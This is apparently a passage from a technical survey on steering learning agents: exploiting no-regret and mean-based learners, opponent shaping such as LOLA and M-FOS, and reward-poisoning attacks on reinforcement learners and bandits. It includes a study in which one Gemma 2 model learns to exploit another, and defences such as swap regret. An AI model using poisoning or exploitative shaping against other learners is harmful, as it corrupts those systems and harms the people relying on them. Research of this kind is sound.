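*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a teacher who knows the game can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner. The result excludes games in which one of the learner's actions is never better than a particular mixture of its other actions. The teacher only has to move slightly away from the tie. If it chooses Bottom 60% of the time, Right earns the learner 0.6 on average and Left earns 0.4, so the learner loses 0.2 on average each time it chooses Left. With a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds,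 it has chosen Left at most 500 times. The teacher earns 2.4 on average when the learner chooses Right and 0.4 when it chooses Left, so it averages at least 2.3 per round overall.

The guarantee is weaker with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which two no-regret learners leave the teacher with less than the Stackelberg value. The paper defines that value by assuming that the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium, but no-regret learners may instead settle into correlated choices that are worse for the teacher. The teacher can still guarantee a lower value that allows for such correlation.

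### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

The teacher can earn more against some learners, such as mean-based ones, which almost never pick an action that has done clearly worse than another so far. Formally, if action i would have earned over γT less total reward so far than action j, the learner picks i with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Multiplicative weights and common versions of Exp3 are mean-based.

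Deng and colleagues give a game in which this is a weakness. The game has one small reward that depends on γ, which is 0.1 here.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The teacher wants to choose Bottom while the learner chooses Right, which earns the teacher 2. But if the teacher commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the teacher loses 2. If the teacher chooses Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions earns the teacher more than 0 on average.

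Now suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far. It starts with Left and keeps its current action in a tie. The teacher chooses Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Middle | Total for Right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | Left |
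| 55 | 0 | −45 | 0 | Left |
| 56 | −1 | −44 | 0 | Right |
| 99 | −44 | −1 | 0 | Right |

The teacher earns nothing in the first 50 rounds, but those rounds give Middle such a bad record that the learner avoids it for the rest of the game. From round 57 on, the learner chooses Right, and the teacher earns 2 in each of the last 44 rounds. Its total is 88, or 0.88 per round. In longer games with a smaller reward for Left, the average approaches 1.

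The learner finishes with a total of −1. The best fixed action would have earned 0, so its regret is only 1. By that standard it has done well, although Middle would have earned it 1 in each of those last 44 rounds.

### A buyer who overpays

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, had already found this weakness in a mean-based buyer. In their example, a seller offers one item per round, worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

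The seller can earn more by giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1. When the item is worth 0.25, the buyer keeps buying at a loss of 0.75 until round 800, when these losses cancel its gains from buying at that value in the free rounds. When the item is worth 0.5, the gains are large enough to keep the buyer buying until the end of the game. When the item is worth 1, buying never causes a loss. The seller therefore earns 1 in each of the rounds from 601 to 800 and in about half of the last 400 rounds, for a total of 400.

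The seller can collect almost all of the 600 that the items are worth to the buyer by offering more possible bids, but only if the buyer is willing to bid more than an item is worth to it. A mean-based buyer that never does this still pays more than it needs to. The seller earns 350 from such a buyer if it accepts only bids of 0.5 or more for the first 400 rounds and then lowers the minimum to 0.25.

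### Why low swap regret limits the teacher

Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret looks separately at the rounds in which the learner chose each action. It measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with the best substitute:

swap regret = max over π of the sum over rounds t of ( r(π(b_t), t) − r(b_t, t) ).

Here b_t is the learner's action in round t, r(b, t) is the reward for action b in that round, and π is a rule that assigns a substitute to each action. In the 100-round game, replacing Left with Right would have gained the learner 1, and replacing Right with Middle would have gained it 44. Its swap regret is therefore 45, although its ordinary regret is only 1.

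Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret is sublinear, the teacher can't earn more than a vanishing amount above the Stackelberg value per round. Over the rounds in which the learner chose any given action, the teacher's moves amount to some mixed strategy. If the learner has low swap regret, that action is close to a best response to the mixture, so the teacher's average payoff over those rounds is at most about the Stackelberg value.

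A learner with only two actions has this protection if its ordinary regret is sublinear. The gain from replacing Left with Right is its regret against always playing Right, and the gain from replacing Right with Left is its regret against always playing Left. Making both replacements gains the sum of the two, which is also sublinear. The teacher also can't beat the Stackelberg value in games where the two players' rewards always add up to the same amount, because any extra reward it earned would leave the learner with less than its guaranteed reward.

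*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that if a learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to T, then in some game a teacher earns more than the Stackelberg value by an amount that also grows in proportion to T. The proof builds the game around that learner's mistakes and may give the teacher a very large number of actions, so a teacher might not be able to exploit the learner this way in the games it actually plays.

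### The best plan is hard to find

Switching from Top to Bottom halfway through works well in the example, but the best plan for a larger game may be hard to find. A mean-based learner's choice depends only on the totals for its actions, so Deng and colleagues describe the teacher's plan as a path through the space of possible totals. The teacher steers the totals into regions where the learner's choice is good for the teacher. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best path.

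Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, any efficient planner will in some games fall short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round. This is true even though the teacher knows both players' rewards and knows that the learner uses multiplicative weights, including its learning rate. It also holds for learners that change their behaviour very slowly. Like the proof about the shortest lesson for a Q-learner, this one uses a travelling salesman problem, but with every distance equal to 1 or 2.

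The games in the hardness proof grow with the number of rounds, so the result doesn't rule out efficient planning for a small game played many times. Assos and colleagues cite efficient methods for games with two actions per player, for learners with a short memory, and for certain auctions and contracts. A teacher that knows the learner's rewards can also compute a Stackelberg strategy efficiently in any game, so it can still find a good plan when the best one is hard to compute.

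### When the teacher does not know the learner's rewards

To find its Stackelberg strategy without knowing the learner's rewards, the teacher has to discover how the learner responds to different mixtures of moves. As in the binary search for the right payment, earlier rounds interfere with each test, because a mean-based learner responds to the average of the whole history. If the teacher has chosen Top in three-quarters of the first 100 rounds and wants to see the response to a mixture with Top only one-quarter of the time, it has to choose Bottom for the next 200 rounds. Returning to the original mixture takes another 600 rounds of Top. Each change triples the length of the history, so 10 changes would take the game to nearly 6 million rounds.

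*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game with M actions in which a teacher needs a number of rounds exponential in M to learn the Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner. A polynomial number is enough against any learner with low swap regret. Mean-based learners are the ones a teacher can exploit most, but their preferences can also take the longest to discover.

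Influencing the learner is even harder if the teacher doesn't know the learning rule. Suppose the teacher chooses Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom, and the learner switches from Left to Right after 50 rounds of Bottom. Perhaps the learner remembers every round, and Right's advantage under Bottom is twice as large as Left's advantage under Top. Or perhaps the two advantages are equal and the learner remembers only the last 100 rounds. If the teacher now commits to Bottom 40% of the time, a learner that remembers every round will choose Right, while one that remembers only the last 100 will mostly choose Left.

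A longer experiment could distinguish these two learners. But if the teacher assumes nothing about the learning rule, no experiment can reveal the learner's preferences, because for any preferences there is some rule that would produce the same behaviour. Assuming that the learner has low regret excludes many of these possibilities, but not all. For example, if Left is always better for the learner, the teacher can never learn from its play how much better, whereas a teacher who can make payments could find out by paying the learner to play Right.

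*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) cites proofs from 2024 that a teacher cannot in general approximate the Stackelberg value if the learner is strategic or noisy. A strategic learner could hide its preferences by acting as if it had different ones.

Their own result is more encouraging, but it requires the teacher to know that the learner is mean-based. The teacher changes its average play a little at a time, rather than jumping between distant mixtures, and watches for when the learner's response changes. It seeks a local Stackelberg strategy, one that no small change would improve by much. More precisely, moving a distance of up to δ from this strategy raises the teacher's reward by at most εδ.

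The number of rounds is polynomial in the size of the game but exponential in 1/ε, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. They also assume that the boundaries between the learner's responses are well separated, and that each response is the learner's best reply to some mixture of all the teacher's moves.

A local solution may be much worse than the global one. In the game with the Stackelberg value of 2.5, always choosing Top earns the teacher 1. Occasionally choosing Bottom lowers this payoff, because the learner keeps choosing Left until the share of Bottom reaches half. A local search that starts at Top therefore stays there. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that local solutions are as good for the teacher as global ones in security games, a widely studied class in which a defender commits to a way of guarding targets.

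### How a learner can resist exploitation

A learner can convert an ordinary no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret by a method that Blum and Mansour published in 2005. The teacher can still lead this learner to the Stackelberg outcome, and may find that outcome faster. The learner benefits because a long false start, like the 50 rounds of Top, no longer brings the teacher more than the Stackelberg value.

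Braverman and colleagues propose a similar defence for their buyer. When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer also compares its results with those it would have got by bidding as if the item were worth 0.25. In the example, this comparison would lead it to stop buying earlier. If the buyer does this for all lower values, the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price in every round.

That protection depends on the item's value changing from round to round. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies a buyer whose value stays the same and is known only to the buyer. Suppose the value is either 0.2 or 0.4. The seller first charges 0.3. A buyer with the higher value learns to buy and one with the lower value learns not to, so the seller soon knows the value. It then charges 0.39 or 0.19 for the rest of the game. Okumura proves that sellers can use this method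 to take almost the whole value from every no-regret learner, including those with low swap regret.

This is consistent with the earlier guarantee. Once the seller knows that the item is worth 0.4 to the buyer, its Stackelberg strategy is to set a price just below 0.4. Low swap regret prevents the seller from earning more than this strategy would, but it doesn't stop the seller from learning the buyer's value.

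Okumura's solution is a learner that can threaten to stop buying. It first explores for a short period in a way that doesn't depend on its value, so the seller learns nothing from this period. It then buys according to an efficient learning rule while testing whether the seller's behaviour still matches that first period. If the test shows that the seller is adapting to the learner, the learner stops buying for good. If the seller doesn't adapt, the learner does as well in the long run as the best fixed action.

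Suppose the seller thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer's value is 0.2 and a 40% chance that it is 0.4. If the seller had to choose one price for everyone, it would charge 0.2, which always sells, because charging 0.4 would earn only 0.16 on average. At a price of 0.2, a buyer with the higher value would keep 0.2 per round. Okumura's learner guarantees this buyer at least that much, whereas the seller's two-stage strategy would leave the buyer only 0.01.

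The threat works because the seller knows the rule in advance and wants to keep selling. It would not deter an attacker who wanted the learner to stop buying, and such an attacker could trigger the test on purpose.

### Looking one learning step ahead

The learners so far have chosen from a short list of actions. Much of the work on opponent shaping concerns learners that adjust a policy's parameters by small gradient steps. Foerster and others introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018.

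Let x be the teacher's parameters and y the learner's, and let V_T(x, y) and V_L(x, y) be their expected rewards. The learner moves y in the direction that raises its own reward:

Δy = η · ∂V_L/∂y,

where η is its learning rate. An ordinary gradient learner in the teacher's place would treat y as fixed and follow ∂V_T/∂x. LOLA instead tries to raise the reward that the teacher will have after the learner's next step, which is approximately

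V_T(x, y + Δy) ≈ V_T(x, y) + Δy · ∂V_T/∂y.

The teacher's choice of x affects Δy, because the learner's gradient depends on x. Differentiating through Δy gives the direction in which LOLA moves x:

∂V_T/∂x + η · (∂²V_L/∂x∂y) · (∂V_T/∂y).

The new term multiplies two effects: how a change in x alters the learner's step, and how much the teacher gains when y moves. (The full derivative has another term, Δy · ∂²V_T/∂x∂y, which LOLA leaves out.)

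Suppose a teacher puts effort x into a shared project and a learner puts in effort y. The teacher's reward is y − x²/2, and the learner's is xy − y²/2. The teacher's effort directly lowers its own reward and benefits it only by making the learner's effort more worthwhile. With ordinary gradient learning, the teacher follows the gradient of its reward with respect to x, which is −x, until it stops working. The learner then stops too, and both earn 0.

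With LOLA, the two effects in the new term are both 1, so the teacher follows −x + η. If η is 0.5, the teacher settles at an effort of 0.5 and the learner matches it, earning them 0.375 and 0.125 respectively. If the teacher instead committed to an effort of 1, the learner would match that too, and both would earn 0.5. LOLA falls short because it accounts for only the learner's next step, but the learner keeps adjusting for many steps.

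The teacher also has to know the learning rule. If it wrongly believed that η was 3, it would settle at an effort of 3 and earn −1.5. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists this dependence on the learner's rule among LOLA's limitations, along with its short horizon and the noise in its estimates of second derivatives. The paper also describes LOLA's main success, which is in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Independent learners usually end up defecting, but two LOLA players can learn tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

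### Treating the learner's training as the environment

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS; Lu et al., 2022) needs no formula for the learner's update. It treats a series of games, with the learner's updates between them, as one larger decision problem. The state consists of all the players' parameters, and each action is the teacher's choice of policy for the next game. The learner then updates by its own rule, which produces the next state. Wang and colleagues' model of a Markov learner had a similar structure.

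M-FOS uses an outer agent for this larger problem and an inner agent that plays the individual games. The outer agent tries to earn the most over the whole series, so it can accept losses in early games if they change the learner in a way that increases later earnings. In the shared project, it could try an effort of 1 and find that this earns more over a long series than 0.5. It could do this without being given η or computing second derivatives.

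In return, M-FOS needs a lot of experience. If a learner needs 100 updates to settle, the outer agent has to let it make all 100 to find out how well one way of teaching works. It then has to repeat the process with many learners, or with the same learner reset to its starting point. Having two agents also makes M-FOS hard to scale up. SHAPER, by Khan and others (2024), replaces them with a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one game to the next.

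### Repaying good outcomes

Duque and others published advantage alignment in 2025 as a less expensive way to shape other learners. An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the player's current policy would earn on average from the same state. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the formula that replaces this advantage in a policy-gradient method. For two players, it is

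A_T*(t) = A_T(t) + βγ · P(t) · A_L(t).

A_T(t) and A_L(t) are the advantages of the current joint action for the teacher and the learner. P(t) is the discounted sum of the teacher's own past advantages, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping.

P(t) is positive if recent play has gone well for the teacher, which makes the teacher more likely to repeat actions that help the learner, or actions that hurt the learner if play has gone badly. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action hurts the teacher by 1 but helps the learner by 1. With P(t) at 2, the new advantage is −1 + 0.9 · 2 · 1 = 0.8, so the teacher learns to help. With P(t) at −2, it is −2.8, so the teacher learns not to help. A learner that responds to its rewards then has a reason to make play go well for the teacher.

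The formula needs only first derivatives, but it assumes that the learner chooses actions according to their Q-values. The teacher must also estimate the learner's advantages, which requires knowing the learner's reward function.

Duque and colleagues argue that errors in these estimates can help. Early in training, a player's policy improves faster than its estimate of what that policy earns, so its advantages are positive on average. This usually makes P(t) positive, so the players favour actions that help each other. The bias fades as the estimates improve, but by then the players may have avoided settling into mutual defection.

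### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues used a method they call ShapeLLM to test whether one language model can shape another's learning. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by writing a single token. The learner's prompt contained the rules and the previous round, and the learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds using PPO, a common policy-gradient method. The shaper, which took the teacher's role, updated only after a trial of five episodes, so it could learn how its play affected the learner's updates. Its prompt also contained a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial.

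After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

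In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to defect almost all the time while getting the learner to cooperate. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and two ordinary learners settle on one of them swerving, which can be either one. The shaper went straight from early on, and the learner learned to swerve.

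In matching pennies, the shaper won far more than the theory allows against a no-regret learner. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so the rewards add up to zero and the Stackelberg value is 0. The shaper chose heads and tails about equally often, so the learner could have averaged about 0 by always choosing heads, but it lost 0.99 per round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. These learners had no effective regret guarantee, and a learner with one would have been much harder to exploit.

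Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not turn it into a shaper, so the extra information alone does not explain the effect. The shapers also succeeded against learners that initially preferred different moves, earning 3.95 to 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each of these learners, so the results don't show that a shaper could exploit a learner it had not trained against. The experiments also used only one small model and games with two moves, and they did not test whether models that could talk to each other would be easier or harder to shape.

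### Raising joint welfare or exploiting the learner

To judge whether shaping is exploitative, it makes more sense to compare the learner's reward with and without the shaper than to look at the total reward. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper raised the total from 2.00 to 4.06, but the learner's own reward fell by 90%. In the stag hunt, where nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners had settled on Hare, the shaper brought about the better equilibrium and both players gained.

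By that test, the same method exploited the learner in three of the games and helped it in two. The difference came from the rewards. In the last row of the table, the learner had the ordinary prisoner's dilemma rewards, but the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until cooperating together was the shaper's best outcome. The learner then earned almost three times as much as it did when playing another ordinary learner.

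When the shaper's reward was instead the sum of both players' rewards, the equilibrium shifted to one in which the shaper cooperates and the learner defects.

Duque and colleagues looked for gains in joint welfare in a larger setting, InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors make decisions over 100 years. The companies choose how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and the investors choose which companies to fund. Spending by one company lowers the risk of damaging events for all of them.

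With the simulation's original settings, even investors who cared almost only about climate scores hardly changed the outcome, so Duque and colleagues made climate spending 70 times as effective. They prove for a simplified version that private and shared interests conflict only when the effectiveness of this spending is in a middle range. If the spending achieves too little, it isn't worthwhile even for the group, and if it achieves enough, each company does it for its own benefit.

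In the adjusted simulation, agents trained with advantage alignment ended with more total wealth than any of the agents trained with PPO, including those with added climate incentives. They reached the same final climate risk, 0.48, while spending less on reducing it, because they spent mainly when the risk was rising and shared the cost. Investment was also spread more evenly across companies. Rewarding PPO agents directly for the group's total worked in small groups but failed with more than two companies and two investors, perhaps because it became too hard to tell whose actions had helped.

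This is evidence that advantage alignment helps a group when everyone uses it, but it does not show that one player can influence an independent learner. All the companies shared one set of parameters, and all the investors shared another. The PPO agents in the main comparison did not share parameters, because sharing made their results worse. If only one company used advantage alignment and the rest were ordinary profit-seeking learners, it would have to change the others' behaviour through its own spending, and they could benefit from that spending without contributing.

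## Which behaviours cannot be taught at an acceptable cost?

Some learners resist teaching because they were designed to tolerate false rewards, but a teacher can also fail with an ordinary learner. The teacher's payment budget may run out, as in the stag hunt, or the reward changes it can make may be too small. The learner may also generalise in a way that ties the target action's reward to the rewards of other actions.

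### Changes that are too small

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher who sees a Q-learner's table and can raise or lower each reward by at most Δ. The cost is the number of steps at which the learner does not yet rank the target actions first, regardless of the size of the reward changes.

The main example is a row of five positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal adds 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The teacher wants the learner to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. From the leftmost position, walking into the wall once and then going right is worth 0.247, while going right immediately is worth 0.385.

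Adding Δ to every reward forever raises a Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ here. The teacher can therefore raise the target action's Q-value by at most 10Δ and lower the other's by at most 10Δ. This closes a gap of at most 20Δ, so to close the gap of 0.139, Δ has to be at least 0.0069. In general, the target is unreachable if Δ is below

(1 − γ)/2 · (largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state).

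Below this threshold, the learner eventually prefers some other action in at least one state, however long the teacher continues. If Δ is also below the same expression computed with the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions, the learner still ends up with its original best policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and that its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

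Zhang and colleagues therefore propose defending the learner by designing the original rewards so that good actions are much better than bad ones. Doubling every gap between good and bad actions doubles the change a teacher needs to make.

They also give a value of Δ above which teaching is certain to succeed. The teacher chooses the Q-values it wants and works out which rewards would produce them. Shifting a Q-value by v can require changing the reward by v, plus another γv to offset a shift in the next state's value. A limit of Δ therefore lets the teacher move Q-values up or down by Δ/(1 + γ), which is enough to close a gap of about 1.05Δ in the example. Teaching is certain to succeed there if Δ is above 0.132, which is 19 times the lower threshold.

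The theory does not determine what happens when Δ is between the two values. In simulations, teachers succeeded with Δ at 0.1, so Δ does not strictly have to reach the upper value. However, the simulated learners used a constant learning rate of 0.9, which the proofs do not cover.

### Fixed and adaptive rewards

The teacher in that construction always makes the same change to the reward for a given action in a given state, regardless of what the learner has learned so far. The learner has to find the new rewards by itself, which can take a very long time. Suppose a learner in a long row of positions goes left on 95% of its steps and right on 5%, wherever it is. Starting at the left-hand wall, it needs about 8,000 steps on average to get three positions to the right, and about 153,000 to get four. Each further position multiplies the time by about 19.

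An adaptive teacher chooses each reward after looking at the learner's Q-table. Zhang and colleagues' method, which resembles NavTeach, starts with the most distant target state, so the learner doesn't have to reach the important states by luck.

In the row of five positions, fixed rewards with the limit Δ at 0.2 left the learner without the target policy for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive method needed about 30 steps with Δ at 1, and a version refined by deep reinforcement learning needed 13. The adaptive teacher had a larger limit, but raising the limit helped fixed rewards only a little. With Δ at 0.1, adaptive teaching was no better than fixed teaching, probably because a single reward could no longer reorder the learner's preferences.

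For k target states, the adaptive method needs at most

k · SAH/(1 − ε) + A/(1 − ε) · (A/ε)^k · D_ε steps.

S, A, H and ε have the same meanings as in the earlier Q-learning results, and D_ε is the expected travel time between the two states farthest apart. In grid worlds whose episodes are not too long, the bound is polynomial in the number of states, S, if the number of target states, k, grows no faster than log S. With two actions and ε at 0.1, the factor (A/ε)^k is 20 for one target state but 8,000 for three. NavTeach's bound grows exponentially with distance but has no such factor, so the factor may come from the method or its proof rather than the task. The bound with this factor holds only if Δ is so large that it never restricts the teacher.

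The evidence that fixed rewards are slow is partly experimental. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound for fixed rewards that can be exponential in the number of states, but an upper bound cannot show that every fixed scheme is slow. In their simulations with 3 to 12 states, the cost of the best fixed rewards they found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of adaptive rewards grew linearly.

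### When rewards cannot go below zero

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires the altered reward itself to stay between 0 and 1. The teacher's cost is the total size of its changes, and this cost is acceptable if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Some target policies are impossible to teach if the teacher cannot lower rewards below 0. Consider an example with two rooms and episodes of two steps. Staying in the first room gives 0.25, staying in the second gives 0.6, and changing rooms gives 1. The target policy is to stay in whichever room the learner is in. A learner that starts in the first room earns 0.5 by staying twice. If it changes rooms and then stays, it earns at least 0.6, even when the teacher lowers the reward for changing rooms to 0. A teacher who could set that reward to −0.2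 would succeed, because changing rooms and then staying would earn only 0.4.

The teacher in this example may not change the rewards for target actions, including the 0.6 for staying in the second room. That restriction makes sense if many episodes start in the second room, because changing those rewards would incur a cost in each of them. If every episode starts in the first room, however, a learner that follows the target never enters the second. The teacher could then make the target teachable by lowering all the rewards in the second room, at little total cost.

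More control over the learner, such as the ability to override its actions, also removes the obstacle. If the teacher only makes the learner stay whenever it tries to change rooms, both choices earn 0.5 and the learner has no reason to prefer staying. If the teacher also replaces the reward for that step with 0, trying to change rooms earns only 0.25 in total. Rangi and colleagues prove that combining overrides with reward changes works for any target policy, and the teacher does not need to know the environment's rewards or transitions. Each attempt to change rooms adds at least 0.25 to the learner's regret, so a regret of 100 allows at most 400 attempts.

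For learners with regret of order √T, the total interference is also of order √T. No method can do better against all of them, because Chen and others (2021) designed one that tolerates any smaller amount.

If rewards are unbounded, a teacher who doesn't know the environment can succeed with a single learner by changing only the rewards. U2 needed a long sequence of learners because it had to find out where actions lead. Rangi and colleagues avoid this step by making each penalty large enough to outweigh anything the learner could gain in the rest of the episode. If average rewards are between 0 and 1 and nine steps remain, the penalty has to cover a possible difference of 9. The total change is again of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. But the theorem relies on a regret guarantee for the original rewards, while the altered rewards cover a much wider range and keep changing as the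 teacher's estimates improve.

### When the target is an average of other options

Even unlimited rewards may not be enough to teach a behaviour if the learner generalises from one option to another. In a linear bandit, each option has a list of numbers called features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner knows the features and estimates the weights, so a reward for one option also changes the learner's estimates of the rewards for other options.

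Suppose there are three options, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the weights are 0.4 and 0.9, the options have rewards of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.65. The third option's reward is always the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can make it strictly the best.

A teacher can easily make (1, 0) the best option by leaving the first weight at 0.4 and changing rewards as if the second weight were 0.2. The options then earn 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and the teacher doesn't have to change the reward when the learner chooses the target.

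The teacher cannot get LinUCB to choose (0.5, 0.5) by using rewards that do not follow the linear pattern, such as 1 for that option and 0 for the others. LinUCB is a standard algorithm that fits weights to the rewards and scores each option by adding an exploration bonus to its estimated reward. The estimate for (0.5, 0.5) is always the average of the other two estimates, and its bonus is always less than the average of the other two bonuses because of the way LinUCB measures uncertainty. One of the other options therefore always has a higher score, so LinUCB never chooses (0.5, 0.5).

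An ordinary UCB learner, which keeps a separate average for each option and ignores the features, has no such protection. The teacher can lower the reward for (0, 1) whenever the learner picks it, and the learner will learn to prefer (0.5, 0.5). Both algorithms are no-regret learners in this environment, so whether the middle option is teachable depends on which algorithm the learner uses.

Other targets can be taught, but not at an acceptable cost. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with options (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), where both weights are 1. The target, (0, 1), earns 1. The other two options' features add up to (0, 4), so their rewards add up to four times the target's. As long as the target earns 1, at least one of the others must earn 2 or more.

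The target would be the best option if it earned −1 and the others both earned −2, but the teacher would then have to lower the target's reward by 2 on nearly every step. Without the option (−1, 2), the teacher can leave the target's reward at 1 and lower the reward for (1, 2) from 3 to 0, so it changes a reward only when the learner chooses (1, 2).

### A test for environments with several states

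Linear MDPs extend this model to several states, with features that describe each pair of state and action. The reward, the probability of each next state and the Q-values of any policy are all weighted sums of these features. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives a convex programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently, for deciding whether a target policy is teachable. Let φ(s, a) be the features, d their number, θ_h the true reward weights at step h, and θ′_h the altered weights. The programme finds the altered weights that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints for every step h:

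1. Q′_h(s, target action) ≥ Q′_h(s, a) + ε, for every state s that the target policy visits at that step and every other action a.
2. φ(s, target action) · θ′_h = φ(s, target action) · θ_h, for the same states.
3. The length of θ′_h is at most √d.

The first constraint makes the target action better than each alternative by at least ε under the altered rewards. The second leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the teacher incurs no cost when the learner takes them. The third limits the size of the altered rewards.

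If the largest possible margin is positive, the teacher uses the altered weights whenever the learner takes an action other than the target policy's or enters a state that the target policy never visits. A no-regret learner then deviates only a sublinear number of times, as with the earlier penalties for off-target steps, so the total cost is also sublinear.

This argument needs one more condition, because the Q-values in the first constraint are calculated as if the learner returns to the target policy after a wrong action, but it may take a second wrong action instead. In the two-room example with every episode starting in the first room, the teacher could lower the rewards for leaving the first room and for staying in the second room to 0. If changing back still earned 1, the learner would do better by changing rooms twice than by staying. The teacher therefore has to discourage the other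 actions in the second room as well. This is easy here, but shared features might prevent it in a larger environment.

When the learner can start in either room and rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the largest margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the target is unteachable. The third constraint alone would not give this result, because it allows negative rewards.

A teacher whose exact target fails the test may still be able to teach something close to it. The programme can allow several actions in a state, as long as all the acceptable policies visit the same states. If they visit different states, the teacher has to test them one at a time.

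### Testing the prediction on learned features

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so the experiments in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* used CTRL, a method that learns features in which a task is approximately linear. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run, and the teacher wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, a car has to climb a hill, and the teacher wanted it to climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, the learner has to balance a pendulum upright, and the teacher wanted the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees.

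CTRL produces different features each time it runs, so the same task can have a positive margin in one run and not in another. The researchers collected 100 environments of each type and ran each for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

| Task | Positive margin: cost sublinear | Positive margin: target learned | No positive margin: cost not sublinear | No positive margin: target not learned |
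|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Predictions of success were more reliable than predictions of failure. In 7% to 12% of the environments without a positive margin, the learner adopted the target anyway. The theorem concerns exactly linear environments and very long runs, so this does not contradict it, but it means that a failed test gives any particular system only weak protection against being taught the target.

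The researchers also tracked learning by the distance between the learner's network weights and the target network's. Two networks can behave alike with very different weights, so a large distance does not prove that teaching failed.

The margin depended on the features as well as the task, so the results support the theory's main claim about generalisation. They do not show that Half-Cheetah or any other task is inherently safe from interference.

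### How far the impossibility proof reaches

Wang and colleagues call a target attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack succeeds at a sublinear cost. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* uses the same definition for linear MDPs. A target is therefore not attackable if every sublinear-cost attack fails on even one no-regret learner. Other learners in the same environment may still be easy to teach, such as ordinary UCB, which ignores features.

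For linear MDPs, the resistant learner is LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values from features and adds an exploration bonus. If the largest margin is negative, a teacher cannot make this learner follow the target in nearly every episode at a sublinear cost. If it could, the learner's data would consist mostly of true rewards for target actions, and its estimates would then give altered weights with a margin of at least zero, which is a contradiction.

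The proof changes one setting of LSVI-UCB, although the paper calls the learner "vanilla". LSVI-UCB uses a penalty to shrink its estimates towards zero. The standard version gives this penalty a weight of 1, but the proof uses 4HS√(dt) in episode t. With 10 states, 10 steps per episode and four features, the weight is 80,000 after 10,000 episodes, and the data cannot outweigh the penalty until at least 640,000 episodes. The modified learner is still no-regret in the long run, but the proof does not show that the standard version resists influence, or that either version does so over a realistic training period.

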